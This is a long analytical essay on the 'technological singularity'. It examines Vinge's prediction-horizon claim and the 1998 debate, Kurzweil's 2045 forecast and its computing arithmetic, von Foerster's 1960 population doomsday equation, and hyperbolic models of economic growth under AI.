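A beginner who plays chess against the world champion cannot reliably predict his moves, because if she could, she could play them herself and would be as strong as he is. But she can be nearly certain that he will win. Under the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent of the available points, and someone rated 800 points above should score about 99 percent. So the more the champion outclasses her, the more confident she can be about the result, even though his moves become no easier to predict.

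The beginner can predict the result only because she knows what the champion wants. If she didn't know whether he was trying to win, lose quickly or arrange his pieces in a pattern, she could predict only that he would probably succeed. She also couldn't predict the winner if two equally strong champions played each other. People could therefore predict a good deal about a world of superhuman minds if they knew what those minds wanted and which of them were strongest. If they knew neither, Vinge would be close to right that prediction fails.

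### The objections of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson arranged the most thorough early debate about the idea. He invited 34 people, including Good, to comment (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did so, Vinge replied, and a public discussion followed for two weeks on a mailing list. They mainly criticized wording like Vinge's remark, reported by the journalist Kevin Kelly and reproduced by Elon University, that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

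In Vinge's experience, most people doubted that anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. He was surprised that Hanson's commenters mostly accepted that possibility but doubted that the machine's superhuman successors would be unknowable.

Vinge liked to say that people could no more understand superhuman minds than a goldfish could understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can think abstractly and also have language and several sciences of the mind, so someone could explain a new kind of mind to them. He added that groups of people already run systems too complex for any one member to grasp. Hanson expected prediction to get gradually harder the further ahead one looks, as it always has, rather than fail suddenly at some point.

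Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, asked what "unpredictable" means. A forecast is rarely certain and only requires some reason to think one outcome more likely than another, as Americans had before their 1996 presidential election. The laws of physics provide such reasons even for superhuman minds, which presumably cannot send signals faster than light. Mathematicians have also proved that no method can solve some computing problems efficiently. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that no mind could reach. However, we can infer little from such limits about politics or daily life after the singularity, and Nielsen wasn't sure how much anyone could say about those.

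Hal Finney, a programmer who joined the public discussion, argued that insects' crude models of people work at the level of detail they need. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it flies away from large animals, which often saves it from being caught. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney suggested that people might likewise foresee some simple facts about superhuman minds, perhaps from general principles of selection. For example, if many such minds compete, those that gather resources and copy themselves should come to outnumber the rest, whatever they think about.

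This reasoning depends on selection among rivals, so it would not apply if one mind controlled everything. The insects' success is also less reassuring than it seems. Cockroaches survive without being able to predict an exterminator's visit, but their instincts come from millions of years of dealing with large animals, and people have no such experience with superhuman minds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that Vinge had combined: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came next. He asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity,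 nobody could tell which present actions would make it go well, so nobody would have any reason to try.

Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that economic reasoning would apply if several independent agents competed. Most importantly, he argued that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so should be able to influence those minds' values. Such minds would have great power to make the world match their values, so we might be able to foresee the world after the singularity just by knowing what their builders want.

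That supplies what the chess beginner needs, knowledge of the stronger player's aims. But it works only if the builders give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom allowed that they might make a serious mistake but treated this as the exception. If such mistakes are the norm, we learn little about the machine's aims from knowing what its builders want. Bostrom conceded that much might remain unknown even if the builders succeed. Someone could know that a machine will maximize pleasure without knowing which arrangement of matter does so, or what it would be like to live in it.

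### What Vinge conceded

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to what he called the mild form of his claim. It held that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for some years, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he still felt drawn to the strong version, in which superhuman minds are unknowable, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it.

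He had even begun to find a less alien kind of superhuman mind plausible. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a human mind. A superhuman mind might likewise have a conscious part no deeper than a person's, which draws on a vast unconscious to make decisions. It would be much like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to it and understand its aims, though they might never learn why its hunches were right.

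The mild claim is much easier to defend than the strong one, but it doesn't identify a point beyond which prediction fails. "Less understandable" is a matter of degree, and a person in 1700 might have said the same of the twentieth century. Hanson complained toward the end of the discussion that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. This is a little unfair, since Vinge also said what sort of change he expected and what would cause it. But anyone who now cites Vinge for the view that the future is unknowable is citing the strong claim, which he could not defend.

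### Does the horizon move as people approach it?

Vinge placed the limit on prediction at an event, the arrival of superhuman minds, so it should stay in place as people get closer. If the event comes in 2030, a forecaster in 1993 could in principle have seen 37 years ahead, one in 2020 ten years, and one in 2029 only one year. Ordinary limits on foresight move forward with the forecaster. Someone who can forecast ten years ahead sees as far as 2003 from 1993, and as far as 2039 from 2029.

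This makes the claim only partly testable. The range of reliable forecasts would also shrink if change merely sped up, with no prospect of a superhuman mind. And bad forecasts don't show that a point beyond which prediction fails is near, since forecasters were often wrong long before anyone worried about AI.

At the 1982 conference, the roboticist Hans Moravec agreed with everything Vinge had said except the word "singularity". Vinge recalled the exchange in a 2008 interview, published by Orban (2024) in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Moravec thought the change would be smooth and intelligible to anyone taking part, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". If people's intelligence rises along with that of their machines, they can see further ahead as they go, and the point beyond which prediction fails keeps moving back. Vinge granted in the interview that his claim might then be "a moot point".

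The point where prediction fails therefore depends on who is predicting. People who stay as they are reach it when minds they can't follow arrive, but for people who enhance their own intelligence by the third or fourth of Vinge's routes, it keeps moving further off, and they may never reach it. Michael Lorrey, who took part in the 1998 discussion, concluded that the singularity is always in the future and that nobody will ever reach it.

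Vinge answered that someone who is enhanced may not remain the same person. A human embryo grows smoothly into a child, and the child contains everything the embryo was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo had come to understand more. If enhancement changes people that much, the beings who find the new world intelligible are not, in any useful sense, the people who were trying to predict it. Smaller enhancements don't raise this problem, because a forecaster who works with a good AI system may see further ahead but is clearly still the same person.

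### A runaway in the same lecture

Vinge's lecture is the founding text for the prediction-horizon meaning of "singularity", but it also describes an intelligence explosion. He quoted Good's argument and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". He saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones, each in less time than the last, and called the result "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

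Early in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. A few pages later, when he imagined how it might fail to happen, he called "the intellectual runaway" its essence. If researchers built one superhuman mind that never improved on itself, the singularity would have happened by the first standard but not by the second. Later readers can therefore quote Vinge accurately in support of either meaning.

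By 1998 Vinge had begun to separate the limit on prediction from the idea of a runaway. His two-point summary does not mention a runaway, and he told Bostrom that very rapid progress was a plausible side effect of superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2007) later made the separation explicit by listing the Intelligence Explosion and Vinge's Event Horizon as different schools of thought. The bolder members of his third school, Accelerating Change, believe that technology follows smooth curves, so people can forecast it. They and the Event Horizon school thus use "singularity" for nearly opposite views of prediction.

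Vinge expected faster minds to bring faster progress. Hanson challenged this in 1998 in *Singularity*, a post to the mailing list. He pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years although human brains had not become any faster, and that computer chips had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without speeding up progress much. His examples show that the speed of minds alone has been a poor guide to the speed of progress, though they don't rule out a runaway once machines do all the thinking.

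### How long the transition takes

Vinge came to think that much depended on whether the takeoff was hard or soft. In the notes he added in 2003, he wrote that a soft takeoff could take decades, perhaps more than a century, which would give people time to plan and experiment. A hard takeoff would give them almost no time. His worst case was an arms race between two countries, each with a secret project, in which decades' worth of spying and countermoves took place in the last few hours.

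Vinge thought a hard takeoff fairly likely, though he said in the interview with Orban that most of his friends disagreed. His main reason was again the comparison with animals, to whom even Stone Age hunters must have seemed impossibly quick to adapt. He also mentioned Slammer, a computer worm that he recalled reaching nearly every vulnerable machine in the world within about 20 minutes. The worm is a poor comparison because it only copied a finished program, while a mind making itself more intelligent has to discover things.

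Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, in which people could watch the early superhuman minds, find out which of their own models had failed, and replace those models. He doubted that anyone could know what superhuman minds would be like, but he told Hanson that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about them.

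## What does Kurzweil predict for 2045?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has worked on AI since the 1960s, predicts the singularity in 2045 and describes the world after it at length. Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030 and doubted that anyone could know what would follow.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a period when technological change is "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". This definition alone is hard to test, since farming and the steam engine also transformed human life irreversibly, but Kurzweil makes his forecast testable by adding two dates and a quantity. He predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who question it and some people by text can't tell which is the machine. By 2045, he predicts, people will be merging with machines, and the nonbiological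 intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005.

### How Kurzweil reached 2045

The argument in *The Singularity Is Near* compares the computing power of machines with that of brains. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second (a 1 followed by 16 zeros), so ten billion people together perform about 10^26. The rest, as reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), goes roughly like this:

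1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world will then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add about 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains combined.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's spending will then add 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

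Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 rather than the early 2030s because matching human brains would not yet be "a profound expansion of our intelligence". AI Impacts asks why the threshold should be a billionfold expansion, when the events of the early 2030s already sound disruptive. Kurzweil gives no reason for that number. At his growth rates, a millionfold threshold would make the date roughly seven years earlier, so the 2045 date depends partly on the threshold he chose.

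The third step also needs very fast growth. Computing power per dollar must rise a billionfold between 2032 and 2045, which takes about 30 doublings, or one about every five months. Kurzweil thinks specialized chips and borrowed idle computers could raise the figure for the early 2030s to 10^20. That would leave 20 doublings, or one every eight months.

Kurzweil expected growth to speed up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each advance in technology supplies better tools for making the next, and that success also attracts more money. He reported that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. On a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his data curved upward.

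His later figures don't show this. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, which works out to a doubling every 16 months. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. At 16 months per doubling, the third step would take until about 2059 from the higher starting figure, or 2072 from the lower one. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity".

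Higher spending and better software could make up the shortfall. Spending ten times as much on computing would save a little over four years, and better software could save far more. If Tadepalli is right that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, software and hardware together double what a dollar buys about every six months, which is close to the pace Kurzweil needs. But Kurzweil's own calculation is different, because it compares the raw speed of machines and brains.

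### What if the brain estimate is wrong?

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by scaling up from small parts of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion instructions per second to match the image processing in a retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the tissue that does this processing, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts's simulation of how people locate sounds gives a similar figure, and a simulation of part of the cerebellum gives 10^15. Kurzweil used 10^16 to be cautious, and allowed 10^19 for copying a particular person's mind, which might require simulating individual neurons.

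These methods assume that the rest of the brain needs about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the parts researchers have simulated. Not everyone accepted estimates in this range. Vinge's 1993 lecture, reprinted as *What is the Singularity?*, describes a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, so computers might be ten billion times too weak.

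Kurzweil replies that even large errors would hardly change the date. If the brain needs 1,000 times as much computing as he thinks, hardware performance has to double ten more times, which he says would take about eight years. The table compares the delays he gives with the delays if the doubling time stayed constant at 12 months, roughly what he reported in 2005, or at 16 months, the figure in his 2024 book.

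| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Extra doublings | Kurzweil's delay | Delay at 12 months per doubling | Delay at 16 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 15 years | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 21 years | 30 years | 40 years |

Kurzweil is right that a poor estimate of the brain's computing power wouldn't change the forecast much, but an error in the growth rate would change it much more because it compounds over decades.

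Hardware is also not enough, as Kurzweil acknowledges. In 2005 he expected researchers to learn the software of intelligence by scanning the brain in ever finer detail, and to have effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts objected that he never showed this work would advance as quickly as hardware. AI became highly capable without such models. Kurzweil now credits neural networks with many layers, an idea the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described to him in 1964. They became practical in the 2010s, once computing was cheap enough. Kurzweil was wrong about where the software would come from, but his emphasis on cheap hardware looks sound.

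### A date without an infinity

None of Kurzweil's curves becomes infinite in 2045. The 2001 essay gives a formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate rises exponentially. The formula still gives a finite number for every year, including about 10^58 for 2100. Nothing special happens to the formula in 2045, when the doubling time is 8.3 months, compared with 8.4 months in 2044 and 8.2 months in 2046.

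Kurzweil derives the general shape from a simple model. If better computers add to knowledge, and knowledge makes computers better, growth is exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, growth is faster than that. The essay's algebra has a slip here, because the exponent in its printed equation grows only with the square of time. The correct solution is the faster curve that Kurzweil describes, and it too is finite on every date.

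Kurzweil writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for how the change will look to people with today's brains. So 2045 is when he expects a smooth curve to cross a threshold he picked, and the forecast could be off by years or decades even if the mathematics is right.

### Why people are supposed to merge with the machines

In the 2005 book, the merger happens through nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell that travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. In the 2024 book, people in the 2030s connect the outer layers of their brains to cloud computers, which act as extra layers of neurons. Kurzweil argues that the biological part of a person's mind has a fixed capacity while the machine part keeps growing, so the machine part will eventually do most of the person's thinking.

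Merging with machines is Kurzweil's answer to the problem that stopped Vinge. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, says the singularity comes when progress is too fast for "unenhanced human intelligence" to follow. People who have merged with machines can keep up, much as Moravec planned to "ride that curve", so Kurzweil feels able to describe life afterward. He predicts that people will live as long as they want and spend much of their time in virtual worlds where they can take on other bodies. Their intelligence will eventually spread through the universe. He admits that he found it hard to see past this point when he wrote his first book in the 1980s. In his 2024 book he is more cautious and concedes that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like after the singularity.

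Reporters sometimes attribute Vinge's claim to Kurzweil. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, writes that Kurzweil predicts an unmistakable break after which technological progress becomes impossible to predict. Kurzweil does think the change will look like a break to unenhanced people, but he has spent much of three books predicting what comes after it. Metatrends' 2026 newsletter *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future* defines his singularity as the point where AI surpasses all human intelligence combined and begins improving itself. This definition leaves out the merger of humans with AI, and Kurzweil expects machines to match all human brains in the early 2030s, not in 2045.

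However, the derivation of 2045 does not show that people will merge with machines. The machines built that year would perform 10^35 calculations per second even if nobody had an implant. A merger also requires progress in surgery and brain science, which the price of computing doesn't measure. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* similarly objects that Kurzweil's forecast requires a far better understanding of intelligence and of people's ability to merge with technology.

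Kurzweil partly closes this gap by definition, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they will come out of human civilization. Under that definition, the predicted merger could come true without anyone connecting to a machine. The prediction is a real forecast only if it means that living people will connect their brains to machines and think much better as a result.

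### Knees, limits and milestones

In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterward explosive. In 2024 he wrote that the curve had begun to steepen sharply in the early 2020s. But an exponential curve has no knee, because it looks the same from every point.

Kurzweil could defend himself with his own parable about a lake. Lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of it, so the owner goes on vacation, and seven doublings later they cover everything. Although the curve has no knee, the last few doublings matter far more to the owner than the first because the lake has a fixed size. In the same way, computers may matter much more as they approach the power of a brain. This is a fair reply, but it makes the date depend on how powerful a brain is, and in the parable the growth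 stops once the lake is covered.

Critics object that exponential growth always hits a limit, as it did for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology levels off, but says another replaces it, as vacuum tubes replaced relays and transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He calculates that the laws of physics leave room for growth through this century. That room does not guarantee that a replacement will be ready on time. In 2001 he expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, but in 2024 he still wrote of the transistor's successors in the future tense.

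Kurzweil also claims that progress has been accelerating since life began. One of his charts plots a series of milestones by how long ago each occurred and how long the next one took to arrive. The points lie close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the next milestone, but only 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

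The chart depends on which milestones people chose, and people remember recent events in more detail. A woman listing the notable events of her life might name one from infancy, several from her school years and several more from the past month. Her list would show the same acceleration. Kurzweil replies that he combined fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis grouped the events into 28 clusters and got a similar line. This is good evidence that Kurzweil did not pick milestones to fit the trend. But everyone who made a list lived in modern times, so combining the lists cannot remove a shared bias toward recent events.

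Taken literally, the chart also points to a singularity in 2005 rather than 2045. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later, about halfway to the present. The personal computer was about 30 years old in 2005, and the Web arrived about halfway through that period too. If every milestone came halfway between the previous one and the present, infinitely many would occur before 2005, the year of the chart. This pattern is hyperbolic growth, and it suggests that the acceleration depends partly on the observer's position in time. The objection doesn't apply to the 2045 date, because Kurzweil derived it from the price of computing.

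### How good is Kurzweil's record?

Kurzweil claims that 86 percent of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were accurate, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions*. A stricter scorer could arrive at a much lower number, because the result depends on how one counts predictions that were vague or came true a few years late.

An overall score also doesn't show which kinds of predictions came true. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^16 calculations per second by the early 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also predicted in 2005 that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow aging, but that did not happen. His record on computing is a good reason to take the 2029 date seriously, but the merger also depends on medicine and brain science, where his dates have been much too early.

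Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has come to look more plausible. In a 2018 survey that he cites, AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026.

### The same dates, but different quantities

Kurzweil has kept both dates. In the Science Friday interview he said that he was sticking with 2045 but that a machine would probably pass the Turing test before 2029. In a more recent conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he noted that Elon Musk expected AGI in 2026. Kurzweil thought 2026 would bring "a lot of things that remind us of AGI" without convincing people.

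His 2029 forecast has become more demanding, though. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarizes a January 2026 podcast in which he said that a machine that passes the Turing test only matches an ordinary person, while AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. People could therefore quote Kurzweil to argue either that the 2029 forecast came true early or that it is still open.

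The quantity attached to 2045 has varied much more. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of the 2024 book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design". Whether or not he intends it, the numbers are hard to pin down:

| Source | What grows | By a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| *The Singularity Is Near*, where it sets the date | machine intelligence created in one year, compared with all human intelligence | a billion |
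| *The Singularity Is Near*, earlier in the same chapter | human intelligence, through the merger | trillions |
| *Ray Kurzweil’s predictions* | people's effective intelligence | a billion |
| *The Singularity is Nearer* | people's minds | many millions |
| Lifeboat Foundation, on the 2026 podcast | intelligence, through the merger | a thousand |

The first row compares the machines built in one year with the whole human race, while most of the others seem to describe what each person gains, so they don't necessarily contradict it. But a thousandfold gain is a much smaller claim than a millionfold one. In 2005 Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of about a thousand brains by 2030. If a thousandfold gain is now enough, the hardware would be affordable by 2030 on his timetable, 15 years before 2045, and the later date would depend on how soon engineers can connect that hardware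 to a living brain.

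## Can a population or an economy grow to infinity by a fixed date?

Kurzweil had to pick a threshold to get his date, but a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a date determined by the curve itself. The best-known such date comes from a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois. They calculated that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

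### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might find better ways to feed and protect itself, and so grow faster. The three researchers therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population, and estimated from the data how steeply it rose.

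They collected 24 estimates of world population, spanning nearly two thousand years, and found the curve that fitted best:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost the function 1/(T − t) again, and the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent.

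On this curve, the population always doubles in about half the time left before the final date. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The table compares the population given by the equation with the actual population.

| Year | Equation, billions of people | Actual, billions of people |
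|---|---|---|
| 1926 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |
| The day before the date | 62,000 | 8.3 |

The equation's population estimate was about 7 percent too low for 1960 and more than three times the actual figure for 2020. With 62 trillion people, each person would have had a little over two square meters of land. The paper was referring to this kind of crowding when it warned that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death".

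The exact day was a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, as the population biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gives an error of ±5.5 years, so the data fitted 2022 or 2031 nearly as well.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also estimated that earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The curve is much less accurate when extended into the past, since it puts the time when there was only one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

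### How the curve failed

Mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in the letters pages of *Science*. According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), however, its equation beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, and the paper came up in a Canadian parliamentary committee and a US Supreme Court abortion case. At first, the actual population was even larger than the equation implied. Systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups, *Papers on World Population*, includes his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Around 1993 the curve overtook the real population, and the gap then widened quickly.

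The mathematician Sarah Hart (2026) points out in *News just in* that the world's population doubled from 2 to 4 billion between 1926 and 1974, and doubled again to 8 billion between 1974 and 2022. Both doublings took 48 years. If growth had followed the curve, the second would have taken about 27 years.

The curve had to fail before 2026 whatever people did, because by the end of 2025 it required the population to double in six months, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Even the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century rarely grew by more than 4 percent a year without immigration, a rate the curve passes in 2002.

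People started having fewer children well before biology could stop population growth. Hart reports that since 1960 the birth rate has fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people, and the average number of children per woman from five to 2.2. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation doesn't, but the paper ends by proposing that people cut the birth rate to about half, or a little over two children per family, which is almost exactly what they have done since.

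Commentators in the autumn of 2026 disagreed about whether this counts as a failed prediction. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, called the estimate "dead wrong". Javier Birchenall, in a reflection in *Science* titled "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", credited the paper with an innovative model and some early successes before its failure. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, objected that Birchenall had missed the joke. Rocha (2026) wrote in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected doomsday in 2026 and wanted people to do something about population growth before the planet's limits did it for them.

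Rocha's reading fits the end of the paper, and it makes the paper less useful for predicting a singularity by fitting a curve. The equation described two thousand years of history and roughly the next thirty, but the fit did not show when people would stop behaving as they had.

### A second date, in 2030

If we plot 1 divided by the population over time, hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, and the population would become infinite on the date the line reaches zero. The physicist Victor Yakovenko made this plot with newer data, from 10,000 BCE to 2023, in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He found a nearly straight line from the early nineteenth century to about 2000, and extending it gives a singularity in 2030. Since 2000 the points have risen above the line, so the population is no longer growing along a path that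 would reach infinity.

Yakovenko replaced the hyperbola with a formula that follows it closely at first and then peaks. The fit gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030 and a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. This second forecast looks shaky. DeGeurin puts the current population at about 8.3 billion, already above that maximum, though Yakovenko uses World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's. Hart cites a best estimate of 10.3 billion for the peak, toward the end of the century. Yakovenko's formula is also symmetrical, so it makes the population fall as fast as it rose. There is no evidence for this symmetry in birth or death rates yet.

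### More people, more ideas

Economists have a simple explanation for why population growth sped up for so long. A larger population has more inventors, and an idea such as the plow can help everyone at once, so technology improves faster. Better technology produces more food, which for most of history allowed more children to survive.

Two equations describe the loop. Let A be the level of technology, N the number of people, and c and m constants.

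1. dA/dt = c × N × A
2. N = A / m

In the first equation, each person improves technology a little each year, and improves it more when there is more existing knowledge to build on. In the second, people live near subsistence, so the population grows until it uses up whatever the technology can provide. If we combine them, we get dN/dt = c × N², so the growth rate is c × N and doubles whenever the population does. The solution is a hyperbola, N = 1/(c × (T − t)).

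If we round von Foerster's exponent to 1, c is 1 divided by 179 billion. The population should then grow by 1.1 percent a year when there are 2 billion people, 2.2 percent when there are 4 billion, and 4.5 percent when there are 8 billion. The first two figures are roughly right for the twentieth century. The third is too high, since growth today is about 1 percent or less.

The economist Michael Kremer tested this mechanism in 1993 with population estimates going back a million years. According to a reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, he found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to some power of the population until a couple of centuries ago. Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the Old World had the most people and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.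 This ranking fits the theory, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The loop broke because the second equation stopped holding once people became rich enough that they no longer had more children as their incomes rose. Kremer adjusted his model to allow for this. If the population stays constant, the first equation makes technology improve at a constant rate, c × N, which is ordinary exponential growth. Technology still helps to produce more technology, but it no longer increases the number of inventors.

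AI that does research could make the second equation hold again. Scientists take more than twenty years to raise and train, but a country can turn money into chips much faster. If those chips run AI researchers, N once again grows with output. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) says hyperbolic growth is back "as a hypothesis about software". In the software version, AI improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, and growth is hyperbolic if the returns to research are above 1. The economic version is broader because the extra output also pays for more chips, factories and power plants.

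### Roodman's curve for the world economy

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied von Foerster's method to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, using estimates back to 10,000 BCE. He wanted an "outside view", a forecast based on the long-run record rather than on knowledge of the present economy. His model included random shocks that could push the economy off its path, so an early plague, for example, could delay later growth.

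In Roodman's preferred fit, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of the economy makes it grow about 46 percent faster. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the model is correct, which most readers will doubt. Roodman calls the outcome "crazy" and notes that it conflicts with the laws of physics.

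The model also fits the recent past less well than the long run. If we ignore the shocks, a world economy on the model's curve would have been 28 years from infinity in 2019 and should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year. But gross world product took from 2000 to 2019 to double, an average growth rate of only 3.7 percent a year. By 2019 the world economy was already falling behind the curve, as the population had done in the 1990s.

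Roodman's best argument for taking the curve seriously is that steady growth is harder to explain. Standard economic models produce steady growth only if economists assume that population or technology grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every factor in the model can feed back into every other, growth almost always speeds up or dies away. Yet American output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while population growth fell from 2.9 percent to 0.7 percent. Roodman concludes that economists have no straightforward theory to explain this steadiness, so it might be temporary.

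*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, points out that some growth models fit both the long acceleration in growth and the lack of acceleration since 1880. In those models, growth speeds up only while more output leads to more people. On this view, the last 140 years don't refute the theory, but they make Roodman's date unreliable, because his curve assumes that this feedback loop is still intact. The date would become relevant again only if AI restored the loop.

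### When does a growing economy reach infinity?

In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out how strong the loop has to be. A simple version of their argument has a fixed number of people, L, a stock of machines, K, and a stock of ideas, A.

- Output is A × K^α × L^(1−α), and people invest a fixed share of it in new machines.
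- New ideas per year are proportional to K^β × A^φ.

The exponents α and β measure how much machines contribute to production and to research, and automation raises both. The exponent φ measures how much existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones, as in Sandberg's equation. If φ is negative, ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. When φ is below 1, output reaches infinity in finite time if β is greater than (1 − α) × (1 − φ).

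| α, in production | β, in research | φ | (1 − α) × (1 − φ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | growth slows |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | infinity on a finite date |
| 1/3 | 1 | −1 | 1.33 | growth slows |
| 2/3 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 | infinity on a finite date |

In Sandberg's equation, where the growth of knowledge depends only on existing knowledge, φ has to be above 1 for knowledge to reach infinity by a fixed date. Here φ can be well below 1, because machines help produce ideas and ideas help produce machines. Roodman also notes that growth can explode even while ideas get harder to find. But the third row shows that automating all research might not be enough if ideas quickly become harder to find and people still do most other work.

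*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a more recent model of the same kind, in which firms use accumulated data to automate tasks. It proves that data or capital alone produces only finite growth, but that together they can make output grow without bound by a finite date, when the economy is fully automated. The proof is about the model's equations and does not show that real firms could automate every task, which the infinite output requires.

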